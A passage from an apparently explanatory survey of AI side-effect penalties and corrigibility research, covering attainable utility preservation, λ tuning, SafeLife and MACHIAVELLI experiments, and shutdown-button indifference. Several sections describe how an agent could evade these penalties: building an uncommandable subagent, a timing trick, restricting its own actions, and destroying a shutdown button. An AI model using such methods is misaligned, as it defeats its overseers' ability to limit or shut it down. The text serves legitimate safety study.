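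The 2019 proofs assume that the agent acts optimally and can observe the complete state, and that the number of states is finite. The theorem about shutdown also assumes that only the long-run average matters. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say nobody yet formally understands when an agent that seeks power in their sense takes it away from others.

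The theorems establish even less about trained systems. Designers try to choose good reward functions, so a count of all possible ones doesn't give the probability that a real system will seek power. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. But he has since added a note to his 2020 posts warning against treating a reward function as the goal of the system it trains. Reward changes how a system behaves during training, but the system may never pursue reward.

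Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems fall well short of predicting a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an AI might find power useful without wanting it enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad also describes an environment called Dreamland, in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep forever. The theorems then imply that most reward functions favour going there. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But it seems more likely that a capable agent would see that all these states are much the same, in which case counting them reveals little about what it will do. Impact measures have the same difficulty when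 their results depend on how someone divides the world into states.

These objections weaken the case for expecting trained systems to seek power. A penalty on power could still be worthwhile as a precaution, but only if it works on an agent that does seek power, and the theorems don't address whether it does.

### Measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own goal

Turner first considered adapting AUP to a very capable agent by using survival as the only auxiliary goal, since most ways of gaining power also make survival easier. But the agent could build a machine that monitors its behaviour and restricts the agent whenever it tries to maximize its survival. The agent's measured ability to survive would then stay the same while its actual power grew.

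Turner proposed four changes. The first is to use the agent's own task reward as the auxiliary reward. An agent usually gains power to do better at its own goal, and it can't get better at that goal without changing its measured ability to achieve it. The second change leaves out the reward the agent earns immediately, so the penalty covers only its future ability.

Third, Turner changed the scale. The original formula divides the penalty by the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so the penalty shrinks as the agent grows more powerful. He divided instead by what the agent would lose by waiting for one step. This also helps with the off switch. Disabling it now gains the agent almost nothing over disabling it one step later, but dividing by a similarly small number keeps the penalty from vanishing. The fourth change counts only gains, so that the agent can follow a less ambitious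 plan or use up a one-time reward without a penalty. The result is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s')]-\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'')]\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $s'$ is the state after the agent's action and $s''$ is the state after the no-op.

This formula has a serious problem in the example of the robot that can cross the room in two moves through the vase or four moves around it. With γ at 0.9, the first move on the straight path raises the best remaining return from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.1. Waiting for one step would have lost 0.09, so the ratio is 1.11. On the path around the vase, the first move gains nothing, but the second and third each have a ratio of 1.11. The last move on either path has no penalty, because nothing remains to be achieved.

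| Robot's choice | Discounted reward | Discounted penalty | Straight path better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 0.9 | 1.11λ | – |
| Way round | 0.729 | 1.9λ | always |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | λ is below 0.81 |

The robot breaks the vase if λ is below 0.81 and stays still if λ is higher. No value of λ makes it go around the vase, because the safer path has a lower reward and a larger penalty. Krakovna objected that this version of the penalty can't avoid side effects even in principle. She also agreed with Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the power theorems, that an agent using it would probably either maximize the task reward or do nothing, depending on λ. Turner accepted that this version was unsuitable for preventing ordinary breakage and meant it only for superhuman agents.

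He had tested it only in the small world with an off switch. The agent left the switch alone when λ was above 0.125, whereas the original model-free version needed λ to be above 1. Turner attributed the difference to the penalty for moving toward the goal. The agent may therefore have left the switch alone only because completing the task was no longer worth the penalty.

Shah also doubted that the idea made sense, since almost any useful step toward a goal makes the agent more able to achieve it. Turner compared his proposal to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager would be allowed to repair broken machines, make people work longer hours or find better steel. A human manager could ask the owner what the instruction meant, but the designer of a formula has to settle such cases in advance.

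### Why a subagent's effects don't count

Turner's machine that restricts the agent is one case of a more general loophole. In *Appendix*, a 2020 forum post about how a subagent could become powerful, Armstrong describes an agent, A, that earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters. A robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is for A to reach a red button accessible only by teleporting.

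At the start, A is two moves from a teleporter, and teleporting takes one more. With γ at 0.9, its attainable utility for the auxiliary goal is $0.9^3$, or 0.729. Entering a teleporter would raise this to 0.9. If the penalty is large enough, A zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter, as its designers intended.

But A can also build a subagent from nearby parts. It programs the subagent to stay out of the way if A ever heads for the red button, and otherwise to get the blue button pressed by any means. The auxiliary Q-value of building the subagent is calculated as if A will pursue the red button from then on. Under that assumption, the subagent doesn't interfere and A can reach the red button as easily as before, so building the subagent has no penalty. But A never actually heads for the red button, so the subagent goes straight to a teleporter.

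A then does nothing. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty on every later step is

$$\big|\,Q_i(s,\varnothing)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|=0$$

The subagent is already part of $s$, so it appears in both terms of the subtraction, and the penalty is therefore zero no matter what the subagent does.

The baseline of inaction since the start is harder to evade because the subagent doesn't exist in it. The table compares the penalties under that baseline, counting only A's ability to reach the red button. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility penalizes both losses and gains. The last row adds a subagent that destroys all the teleporters.

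| Event | A's ability to reach the red button | Relative reachability penalty | Attainable utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays two moves from a teleporter | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| A enters a teleporter | 0.9 | 0 | 0.171 |
| The subagent enters a teleporter | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| The subagent destroys every teleporter | 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

Both methods still penalize A for options it loses because of the subagent. But AUP was also supposed to limit power, and it records no gain when the subagent becomes powerful. Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine AUP more than relative reachability. However, relative reachability offered less protection to begin with, because it wouldn't have penalized A if A itself had entered the teleporter. With stepwise inaction, both penalties would be zero in the last two rows.

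The third row also requires A to give up some control. If A could order the subagent to take it to the red button, A's own measured ability would rise. The penalty therefore gives A a reason to build a powerful subagent that it can't fully command. Such a subagent is probably more dangerous than one under A's full command.

### Proposed repairs

One reader suggested choosing auxiliary goals that two agents can achieve more easily than one, so that building a subagent would always incur a penalty. Armstrong replied that A needs only one subagent design that doesn't help with those goals. He considered the building process the part of his argument most open to criticism, because A has to assemble the subagent without changing its own ability to achieve any of a large set of goals. But the penalty for doing this doesn't have to be zero, only lower than the penalty for A's other plans.

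Inaction rollouts, which compare predicted futures, help only if they predict what A will actually do. If a rollout assumes a different policy, the subagent can behave well while A follows that policy and act freely otherwise. If the rollout correctly assumes that A will do nothing, the subagent can't distinguish the prediction from reality, so the penalty counts its effects when A builds it. But Armstrong points out that, from then on, the penalty works like one that uses the baseline of inaction since the start. It can detect lost options but still misses most of the subagent's power.

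Designers could instead include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, but the formula would then have to identify subagents. Armstrong asks how it should treat a boulder that A sets rolling past the red button, since momentum keeps the boulder from turning toward the button just as programming keeps the subagent from doing so. Designers could avoid this question by having the formula count everyone's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, but that would give A a reason to stop people from becoming too capable.

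Turner hoped that using the agent's own goal would remove the reason to build such a subagent. Armstrong replied with a timing trick that another forum user, Ofer, had first pointed out. Suppose A can finish the subagent on turn 5. A programs it so that, if finished on turn 5, it holds A still for one turn before it starts maximizing the task reward. If A finishes it on turn 6 instead, it starts immediately. The subagent begins maximizing on turn 6 in both cases, so finishing on turn 5 gains A nothing over pausing for a turn, and the penalty is zero.

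An agent can also exploit the loophole alone by restricting its own future actions, which keeps its measured abilities low while it carries out a plan that the penalty was supposed to prevent. For example, if it makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can pass a forbidden button without becoming more able to press it. Armstrong describes this as replacing a limit on what an agent can do with a weaker limit on what it actually does. His older measure with Levinstein avoids this problem because it compares the world with one where the AI never started, and so counts a subagent's effects. But it still needs a list of variables and an exemption for the effects people want.

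Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis and wondered whether another design could remove the incentive. In a comment on *Appendix*, he called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main remaining challenge in impact measurement. He gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. Turner and Multicore still list subagents as a way around current impact measures. Armstrong's examples show that a sufficiently capable agent could exploit these formulas, but not how likely a trained agent is to discover how.

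## Setting the strength of the penalty in larger environments

Even an agent that never finds a loophole will behave badly if its penalty weight λ is wrong. If λ is too low, the agent accepts damage whenever that saves a little time, and if it is too high, the best policy is to do nothing. In the robot and vase example, any λ between 0.171 and 0.9 protected the vase and still let an agent make an omelette. The designers could calculate that range because they knew every plan and its consequences, but they won't know these in a larger environment.

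### Starting high and lowering λ

Designers can start with λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it in steps until the agent does useful work. They stop there, hoping that the first useful behaviour is also the least disruptive. They don't need a list of side effects to do this.

A plan with a task reward of $u$ and a total measured impact of $d$ scores $u - \lambda d$, and doing nothing scores 0. As λ falls, the first plan to beat doing nothing is the one with the highest ratio of $u$ to $d$, which isn't always the safest plan. In the vase example, the straight path has a reward of 0.9 and an impact of 1, and the path around the vase has a reward of 0.729. Real impact measures often penalize harmless movement, so the path around the vase may also have some measured impact. The table shows how the robot's choice depends on the size of that impact.

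| Measured impact of the way round | Robot stays still | Robot goes round | Robot breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | λ above 3.645 | λ from 0.214 to 3.645 | λ below 0.214 |
| 0.8 | λ above 0.911 | λ from 0.855 to 0.911 | λ below 0.855 |
| 0.9 | λ above 0.9 | never | λ below 0.9 |

If the designers start λ at 10 and halve it each time, the robot in the first row goes round the vase once λ reaches 2.5. In the second row, the robot stays still at 1.25 and breaks the vase at 0.625, because the designers have skipped the safe range. They see that the robot has finally begun to deliver its box, and may not notice the broken vase. In the third row, smaller steps wouldn't help.

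The procedure also does not protect against a plan whose impact the measure misses. Armstrong's subagent has a penalty of zero, so the agent would build it even at the highest λ. And the designers have to test each value either in a simulation, which may differ from the real environment, or in the real environment, where the first value that is too low causes damage.

### Abrupt trade-offs in SafeLife

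The SafeLife test suite let researchers try different values of λ in worlds too large to analyse by hand. Its worlds follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. The number of live neighbours determines whether a cell comes to life, dies or stays as it is, and simple patterns can develop chaotically. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. The eight cells around the agent otherwise stay as they are, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by approaching it.

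The agent earns reward for creating patterns in marked areas, removing red cells or reaching an exit. Fragile green patterns stand in the way, and the task reward does not account for them. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, a report on the website of the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, describes experiments that trained agents on these tasks with a simple side-effect penalty and a range of λ values.

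In the removal task, λ made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Above that, task performance fell quickly before side effects dropped to near zero, so no intermediate value gave an agent that was both useful and safe. In the creation task, the combined score weighted side effects heavily, and every agent scored worse than one that did nothing. In the navigation task, no value of λ reliably taught the agent to cross yellow patterns, which soon recover from a disturbance, instead of fragile green ones. *SafeLife 1.0* adds that even mild penalties almost stopped this agent from finding the exit, without making it any safer.

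A careful policy may still have been possible in these experiments. The agents may have failed to learn it because a penalty discourages the exploration an agent needs to discover that it can do the task safely.

### One learned goal in the Game of Life

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. These tasks have billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds, so an agent would need far too much experience to learn Q-values for a reward that gives each state its own random number.

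They therefore let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it, on what the agent saw. The autoencoder compressed each view of the grid to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent learned Q-values for that reward over the next million steps, then trained on the task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps. The penalty was the one from 2019 without its scale, so the values of λ aren't comparable with those from 2019. During this last stage λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. This reversed the procedure above and let the agent start learning the task while the penalty was weak.

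The researchers compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty and used the standard learning algorithms PPO and DQN. The third had an auxiliary reward from a random projection, a fixed random formula that turns the view into one number. The fourth, called Naive, received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting condition. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent, and disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

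The table compares the agent that used the autoencoder with the PPO agent, which learned by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static world | higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, static world with more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, world with randomly appearing cells | 111% of PPO's | 39% |
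| Remove patterns, static world | about the same | about 75% |

The Naive agent caused fewer side effects than the penalized agent in the removal task and in the world with more green cells, but it earned less reward. In the world where cells appeared at random, the Naive agent usually earned nothing. The random projection worked well only in that world, where it removed about half of PPO's side effects. DQN eventually earned more reward than the penalized agent in the first task, but did extremely poorly in the world with random cells.

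It is surprising that a penalty could raise the task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that it may have guided the agent's learning, as extra rewards sometimes do. The agents had room to improve because they were far from optimal, whereas a penalty can't improve on a policy that is already optimal for the task.

The method removed only a quarter of the side effects in the removal task. In the world with more green cells, the agent took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO, and still earned less reward. The researchers had tuned their settings only on the first task. A further experiment on that task showed how much the results depended on λ.

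| Final λ | Task reward | Side-effect score | Side effects per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (PPO) | 31.4 | 4.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | – |

With λ at 0.1, the agent avoided about half of the side effects while losing almost no reward. Raising λ to 0.5 removed 61% of its reward, and at 5 it stopped moving. Above 0.1, the agent became safer only by doing less, and it caused slightly more damage for each unit of reward it earned.

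With the same settings, side effects were 28% of PPO's in the main comparison but 52% here, on different randomly generated levels. The researchers tested most agents on the same eight levels used for training. When every episode used a new level, the penalty reduced side effects by only 16% to 22%, depending on how many numbers the autoencoder produced.

Adding more auxiliary rewards made the results worse, although it had helped in the small gridworlds. With four auxiliary rewards, the task reward fell to 9.6 and the side-effect score rose to 3.77, close to the score with no penalty. With eight, the agent earned almost no reward. Turner and colleagues had no firm explanation. The experiment shows that a penalty with no information about green cells can protect some of them in a large world, but it doesn't show that designers could find the right settings without a side-effect score to check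 them against.

### Penalizing only the final change

λ is also hard to choose because the total penalty can depend on how long a task takes. Suppose a robot moves a chair out of its way, works for ten steps and puts the chair back. If the penalty is λ for each step the chair is out of place, the total is 10λ. A slower robot would receive a larger total penalty for the same temporary change.

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, propose "distance-impact penalties", which use a measure of distance between states. They prove that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. The simplest way to get this property is to penalize each change in the distance $d$ from a reference state, so that the intermediate terms cancel:

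$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lambda\big[d(s_{t+1})-d(s_t)\big]=\lambda\big[d(s_T)-d(s_0)\big]$$

Moving the chair now adds λ to the penalty and putting it back subtracts λ, so the total is zero. If the robot leaves the chair out of place, the total penalty is λ however long the task takes. The weight λ is then the amount of task reward the designers would give up to avoid one unit of lasting change.

In gridworld tests, these penalties prevented side effects and still let agents complete their tasks. However, a penalty on the final state misses any harm that leaves no trace by the end, such as frightening somebody. It also rewards the agent for restoring things. If the distance measure counts the task's intended result as a change, this includes undoing that result, which is called offsetting. Designers still have to choose the distance measure and λ.

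### Adjusting λ while the system runs

A fixed λ can also become wrong when conditions change. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, May 2026) proposes Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method that keeps adjusting λ.

At each step, a main agent considers several candidate actions and gives each a usefulness score, $U(s,a)$. One candidate, $a_0$, is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or leaving the decision to a person. Several evaluators then score every candidate. They can be smaller language models, simple checks or anything else that produces a number. With $q_i$ as the score from evaluator $i$, the penalty is

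$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\big|\,q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\,\big|$$

and the system takes the action with the highest value of $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$. This is the attainable-utility penalty with evaluators' scores in place of Q-values, so nobody has to calculate how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal. Because the differences are absolute, an action that the evaluators consider safer than the default also has a penalty.

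After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the action broke a rule. It then updates λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here α is the rate of loss the designers are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If both are 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps cancel one violation, so λ stays level when one step in ten is a violation. The designers choose an acceptable rate of violations, which is much easier to interpret than a value of λ.

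The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After $n$ steps, the average loss is exactly

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda_n-\lambda_0}{\eta\,n}$$

so it can stay well above α only if λ keeps growing. Overman and Bayati prove that it can't. Above some threshold $\bar\lambda$, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the system always takes the default action. Since the default causes no loss, λ then falls. It never exceeds $\bar\lambda+\eta$, which gives

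$$\text{average loss}\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n}$$

If $\bar\lambda$ is 1, λ starts at 0, and η and α are both 0.1, the bound is 21% after 100 steps and 11.1% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a default that never causes a loss. It also assumes the system observes each loss exactly and immediately, although a limited delay adds only a term that shrinks over time. Random errors that average out are harmless in the long run, but a judge who consistently misses violations can leave a permanent gap between the true rate and the target.

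Finally, at least one evaluator must score each alternative differently from the default. If they all give a harmful action the same score as the default, no value of λ will stop it. If the scores barely differ, $\bar\lambda$ becomes very large. For example, if a harmful action is 5 points more useful than the default and the evaluators' scores for the two differ by a total of 0.1, λ has to reach 50 to block the action. If λ rises by 0.09 per violation, that takes 556 violations in a row.

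### Results in text adventures

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can often gain by harming or deceiving other characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main agent, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the available action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps, with λ starting at 0 and η at 0.1.

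| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In the first game, the 10% target roughly halved the violations, from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, a drop smaller than the variation between runs. In the second game, the same target cut violations by 73% but also cut the reward by 24%. The method slightly missed the 5% target in both games, which the theory allows in such short runs.

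The experiment is a better test of the update rule than of the evaluators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the violations for every available action, and the system used those labels to choose the default. A designer with these labels could forbid the actions that add violations and wouldn't need an impact penalty. The theorem assumes that the loss can't exceed 1, but as the paper defines it, the loss can exceed 1 when one action breaks several rules.

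In a separate coding experiment, the method kept the rate of deliberately harmful changes close to several target rates, but the system solved fewer problems than it did without oversight.

An experiment in a small gridworld compares the method with a fixed λ. The agent crosses a grid to reach a goal and should avoid cells that contain animals, which are common in summer and rare in winter. In winter, the agent with λ fixed at 0.2 waited for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells in a 70-step sample, while the agent with an adjustable λ visited 36. The adjustable agent harmed more animals than the fixed one that winter (55 compared with 19) but fewer in summer (61 compared with 88). Over longer runs, the two had almost the same violation rate, about 22.5% and 22.9%, but the adjustable agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one 62.

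### What a long-run rate leaves out

The system can only respond to losses that somebody observes. If an agent's change to a program causes a failure months later, λ keeps falling in the meantime. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in practice labels are often sparse or come from a judge that makes mistakes.

They also say the method is not well suited to rare catastrophes. One catastrophe in 10,000 steps adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average loss, well within a 10% target. Since no loss can exceed 1, the catastrophe would raise λ by at most 0.09, and only after it had happened.

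The update rule also gives the agent more freedom after a period of good behaviour. With η and α at 0.1, 1,000 steps without a violation lower λ by 10, and it would then take 112 violations in a row to restore it. Once λ is below zero, the penalty becomes a bonus for departing from the default. Designers can prevent this by keeping λ at or above zero, and the upper bound on the average loss still holds. Even then, the penalty weakens until violations occur, so the agent tends to commit violations at the full rate allowed.

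### Ranking goals instead of weighting them

A large enough task reward can outweigh a penalty with any fixed weight. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* proves that a fixed penalty can be enough if the agent's own values have an upper limit, but not if they can be arbitrarily large. A veto on unacceptable actions works in both cases. A related approach is to rank the agent's goals, so that it satisfies the first as well as it can and uses the second only to choose among the remaining policies. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives learning algorithms for ranked goals, proves that they converge to the correct policies, and uses them to impose safety constraints.

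In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) rank the task first but allow some slack, the largest loss of task performance that the designers will accept. Within that limit, the agent minimizes side effects, using a penalty that it learns from human feedback or its own exploration. In the vase example, the best plan is worth 0.9 and the route around the vase is worth 0.729, so a slack of 0.18 is enough to protect the vase. Designers may find the slack easier to choose than λ because it is in the same units as the task. For example, they can allow a delivery to take 10% longer.

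The slack limits how much performance the agent gives up, but not how much damage it does. If every plan within the limit is disastrous, the agent carries out the least disastrous one. With a slack of 0.1, the robot breaks the vase no matter how valuable it is. The approach worked in tests on three kinds of problem. In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) extended it to agents whose side effects depend on one another's actions.

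Sometimes a weighted penalty works better than ranking the objectives. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a maze with several rows of bad tiles, some worse than others. Avoiding any row takes two extra steps, so a sensible agent would go round the worst rows and walk through the milder ones. Neither of the paper's two thresholding methods can produce this behaviour. One limits the length of a detour, but every detour is the same length. With a weighted penalty, designers could choose a λ that makes two extra steps worthwhile only for the worst tiles.

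*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead ranks low impact above the task. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five goals, in descending order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The impact penalty is a version of attainable utility preservation for an agent that can't observe the complete state. It measures how much an action changes the agent's expectations for a set of auxiliary scores.

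The agent still maximizes a weighted sum of the five goals, and the ranking comes from large gaps between the weights. Let $w_4$ be the weight on low impact, $w_5$ the weight on the task, and $B$ the limit on the size of the task reward. (Nayebi writes the weights as α.) The condition for ranking low impact above the task is

$$w_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,w_5$$

An action can gain at most $2B$ on the task, so this works if $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest impact the agent must avoid. If $B$ is 1 and that impact is 0.01, low impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task, and if the impact is a millionth, more than two million times. This is a weighted penalty with a very large λ, and like Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, it requires a limit on the task reward.

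Nayebi's approach also has the usual problem of a very large λ. Under the theorem, any measured impact is a failure, so an agent that can't do its task without changing some auxiliary score should leave the task undone. Designers would have to choose scores that the intended work doesn't affect. Nayebi lists automatically calibrating the gaps between the weights as an open problem.

Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many steps, but the conditions are very restrictive. The safety margin for each goal has to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ includes the sum of all four safety weights. Low impact has the smallest of these weights, so $B_{\max}$ is more than $4w_4$, while the margin for low impact is less than $w_4$. The condition therefore requires

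$$w_4>\frac{8\,w_4\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is true only if γ is below 1/9. Larger gaps can't help, because $w_4$ cancels. With such a low discount factor, a reward two steps away counts for less than an eightieth of its face value, whereas the agents in the earlier attainable-utility gridworlds used a factor of 0.996. The bound on the probability of failure also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With γ at 0.1, ten steps multiply the effect of any learning error by more than a billion.

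## Removing the incentive to act through a chosen part of the world

Designers don't need a penalty weight if they can remove the agent's reason to use a chosen part of the world as a means to its goal. Armstrong's proposal penalized the agent's influence on the world except through one output channel. Here the designers also choose one route, but the agent pursues its goal without a penalty and gets no credit for influence through that route.

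### Ignoring one effect of an action

Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) gives a formula for an idea from Chris Olah, one of Amodei's co-authors, that is close to the "variable indifference" of Amodei and colleagues. Let $A$ be the agent's action, $C$ the outcome it cares about, and $B$ the channel. For example, $C$ might be the reward the agent receives and $B$ the program that calculates it. An ordinary agent then has a reason to rewrite the program.

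Let $d$ be the agent's policy, which may be a random mix of actions, and let $d'$ be any alternative. Taylor scores the alternative as

$$v_d(d')=\mathbb{E}\big[U(C)\big],\quad A\sim d,\;\; A'\sim d',\;\; B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\;\; C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B))$$

The notation $do(A)$ means setting $A$ from outside. When the agent evaluates an alternative, the channel $B$ still responds to the agent's usual behaviour, while the outcome $C$ responds to the alternative. A policy is acceptable only if no alternative scores higher. The agent therefore has accurate beliefs about the channel, but compares its options as if none of them could change the channel.

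Taylor's example is an AI with a shutdown button. Its utility is the number of paperclips it makes, unless somebody presses the button, in which case the utility function rewards shutting down.

| Action | State of the button afterwards | Score if the button counts as unpressed | Score if it counts as pressed | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | unpressed | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 | 5 |
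| Make 10 paperclips | pressed, by people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | unpressed | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and scores 9. Taylor's agent can't settle on any single action. If it shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and making 10 paperclips would score more. If it makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and shutting down would score more. The only stable policy is to choose between these two actions with equal probability. The button is then pressed half the time, so shutting down and making 10 paperclips each score 5, while pressing the button scores 2.5 and destroying it scores 4.5.

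This agent leaves the button alone but behaves strangely. It shuts down when nobody has asked it to and makes paperclips when that will lead people to press the button, so its actual score is always 0. Taylor proposed a policy for a ten-step version of the game, but a commenter showed that it wasn't stable. The corrected policy, also from the comments, is to shut down immediately with probability 4/9 and otherwise make paperclips until somebody presses the button. The agent calculates that this scores about 5.6, but the actual average is 1.1.

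Another comment on Taylor's post described an agent that sees a coin land before it acts. Someone will press a button if it lands heads. The agent should make a paperclip if the button will be pressed and a staple if it won't. Taylor's formula gives the button an even chance of being pressed whatever the coin shows, so the agent ignores the coin and always makes whichever item is worth more. One reader thought this was correct, since the coin matters only through the button. The commenter replied that an AI should notice signs that people are about to shut it down, and limit the damage, without trying to influence their decision.

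Part of the strangeness comes from using the agent's own policy to predict the channel. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to the post, makes the channel artificially independent of the agent's action. This requires a different assumption about what the agent does, and later work assumes a fixed default action.

### Testing for a control incentive

Before removing an incentive, designers need to know whether it exists. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) look for incentives using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show what affects what. The nodes represent the agent's decisions, its utilities (the quantities it maximizes), and other features of the world.

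*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results, so the lecturer has a reason to influence attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no way to influence who falls ill. Reviews of the lecturer's latest paper are irrelevant, because the decision doesn't affect them and they don't affect the test results.

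To define a control incentive on a variable $X$, suppose the agent acts optimally and earns utility $U$. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility it would earn if $X$ alone were changed to the value it would have had after some other decision $d$, with the direct effects of the original decision left as they were. The agent has a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some decision $d$ makes the expected value of $U_{X_d}$ differ from that of $U$.

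Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive on $X$ exactly when it contains a directed path

$$\text{decision}\;\rightarrow\;\cdots\;\rightarrow\;X\;\rightarrow\;\cdots\;\rightarrow\;\text{utility}$$

The agent can have this incentive only if the diagram contains a path. If it does, the strengths of the effects determine whether the incentive exists. Designers can therefore rule out the incentive by showing that there is no path, without measuring any effects, provided they have drawn every arrow that belongs in the diagram.

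Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect how often the user clicks, so a system that maximizes clicks may have an incentive to change those opinions. Its designers want it to adapt to the user's interests without making the user more predictable.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, turns the test into a training method. An AI's designers divide the state of the world into a delicate part, $Z$, and a robust part, $S$. The delicate part is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers may be unable to rank them from better to worse, and may think it wrong to try.

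Practical or legal problems can also make it hard to base rewards on a state. If the delicate state is the program that computes the reward, an agent that alters the program can also delete the penalty for altering it. If the delicate state is an asset's market price, rewarding an agent for moving the price could amount to market manipulation.

From the present step onward, the method removes every arrow to the delicate state $Z$ from the agent's actions and from the robust state. The arrows from the robust state are removed because the agent could otherwise influence a person's beliefs indirectly, for instance through the person's friends. Without these arrows, no path leads from the action through $Z$ to the reward, so the agent has no control incentive on $Z$.

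The arrows still exist in the real world, so the designers remove them only from the calculation that scores the agent. They choose a default action $\bar a$ and score each candidate action $a$ by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{\pi,\;a,\;Z_{\bar a}}\,\big]$$

This is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$, while the delicate state develops as it would have after the default action.

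Suppose a system shows a user two articles, a week apart, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. The first article can be balanced or inflammatory. The user is slightly more likely to click on the balanced one, but the inflammatory one changes the user's tastes and makes a click on the second article much more likely. The default is the balanced article.

| First article | Chance of first click | Chance of second click | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with tastes as under the default |
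|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflammatory | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

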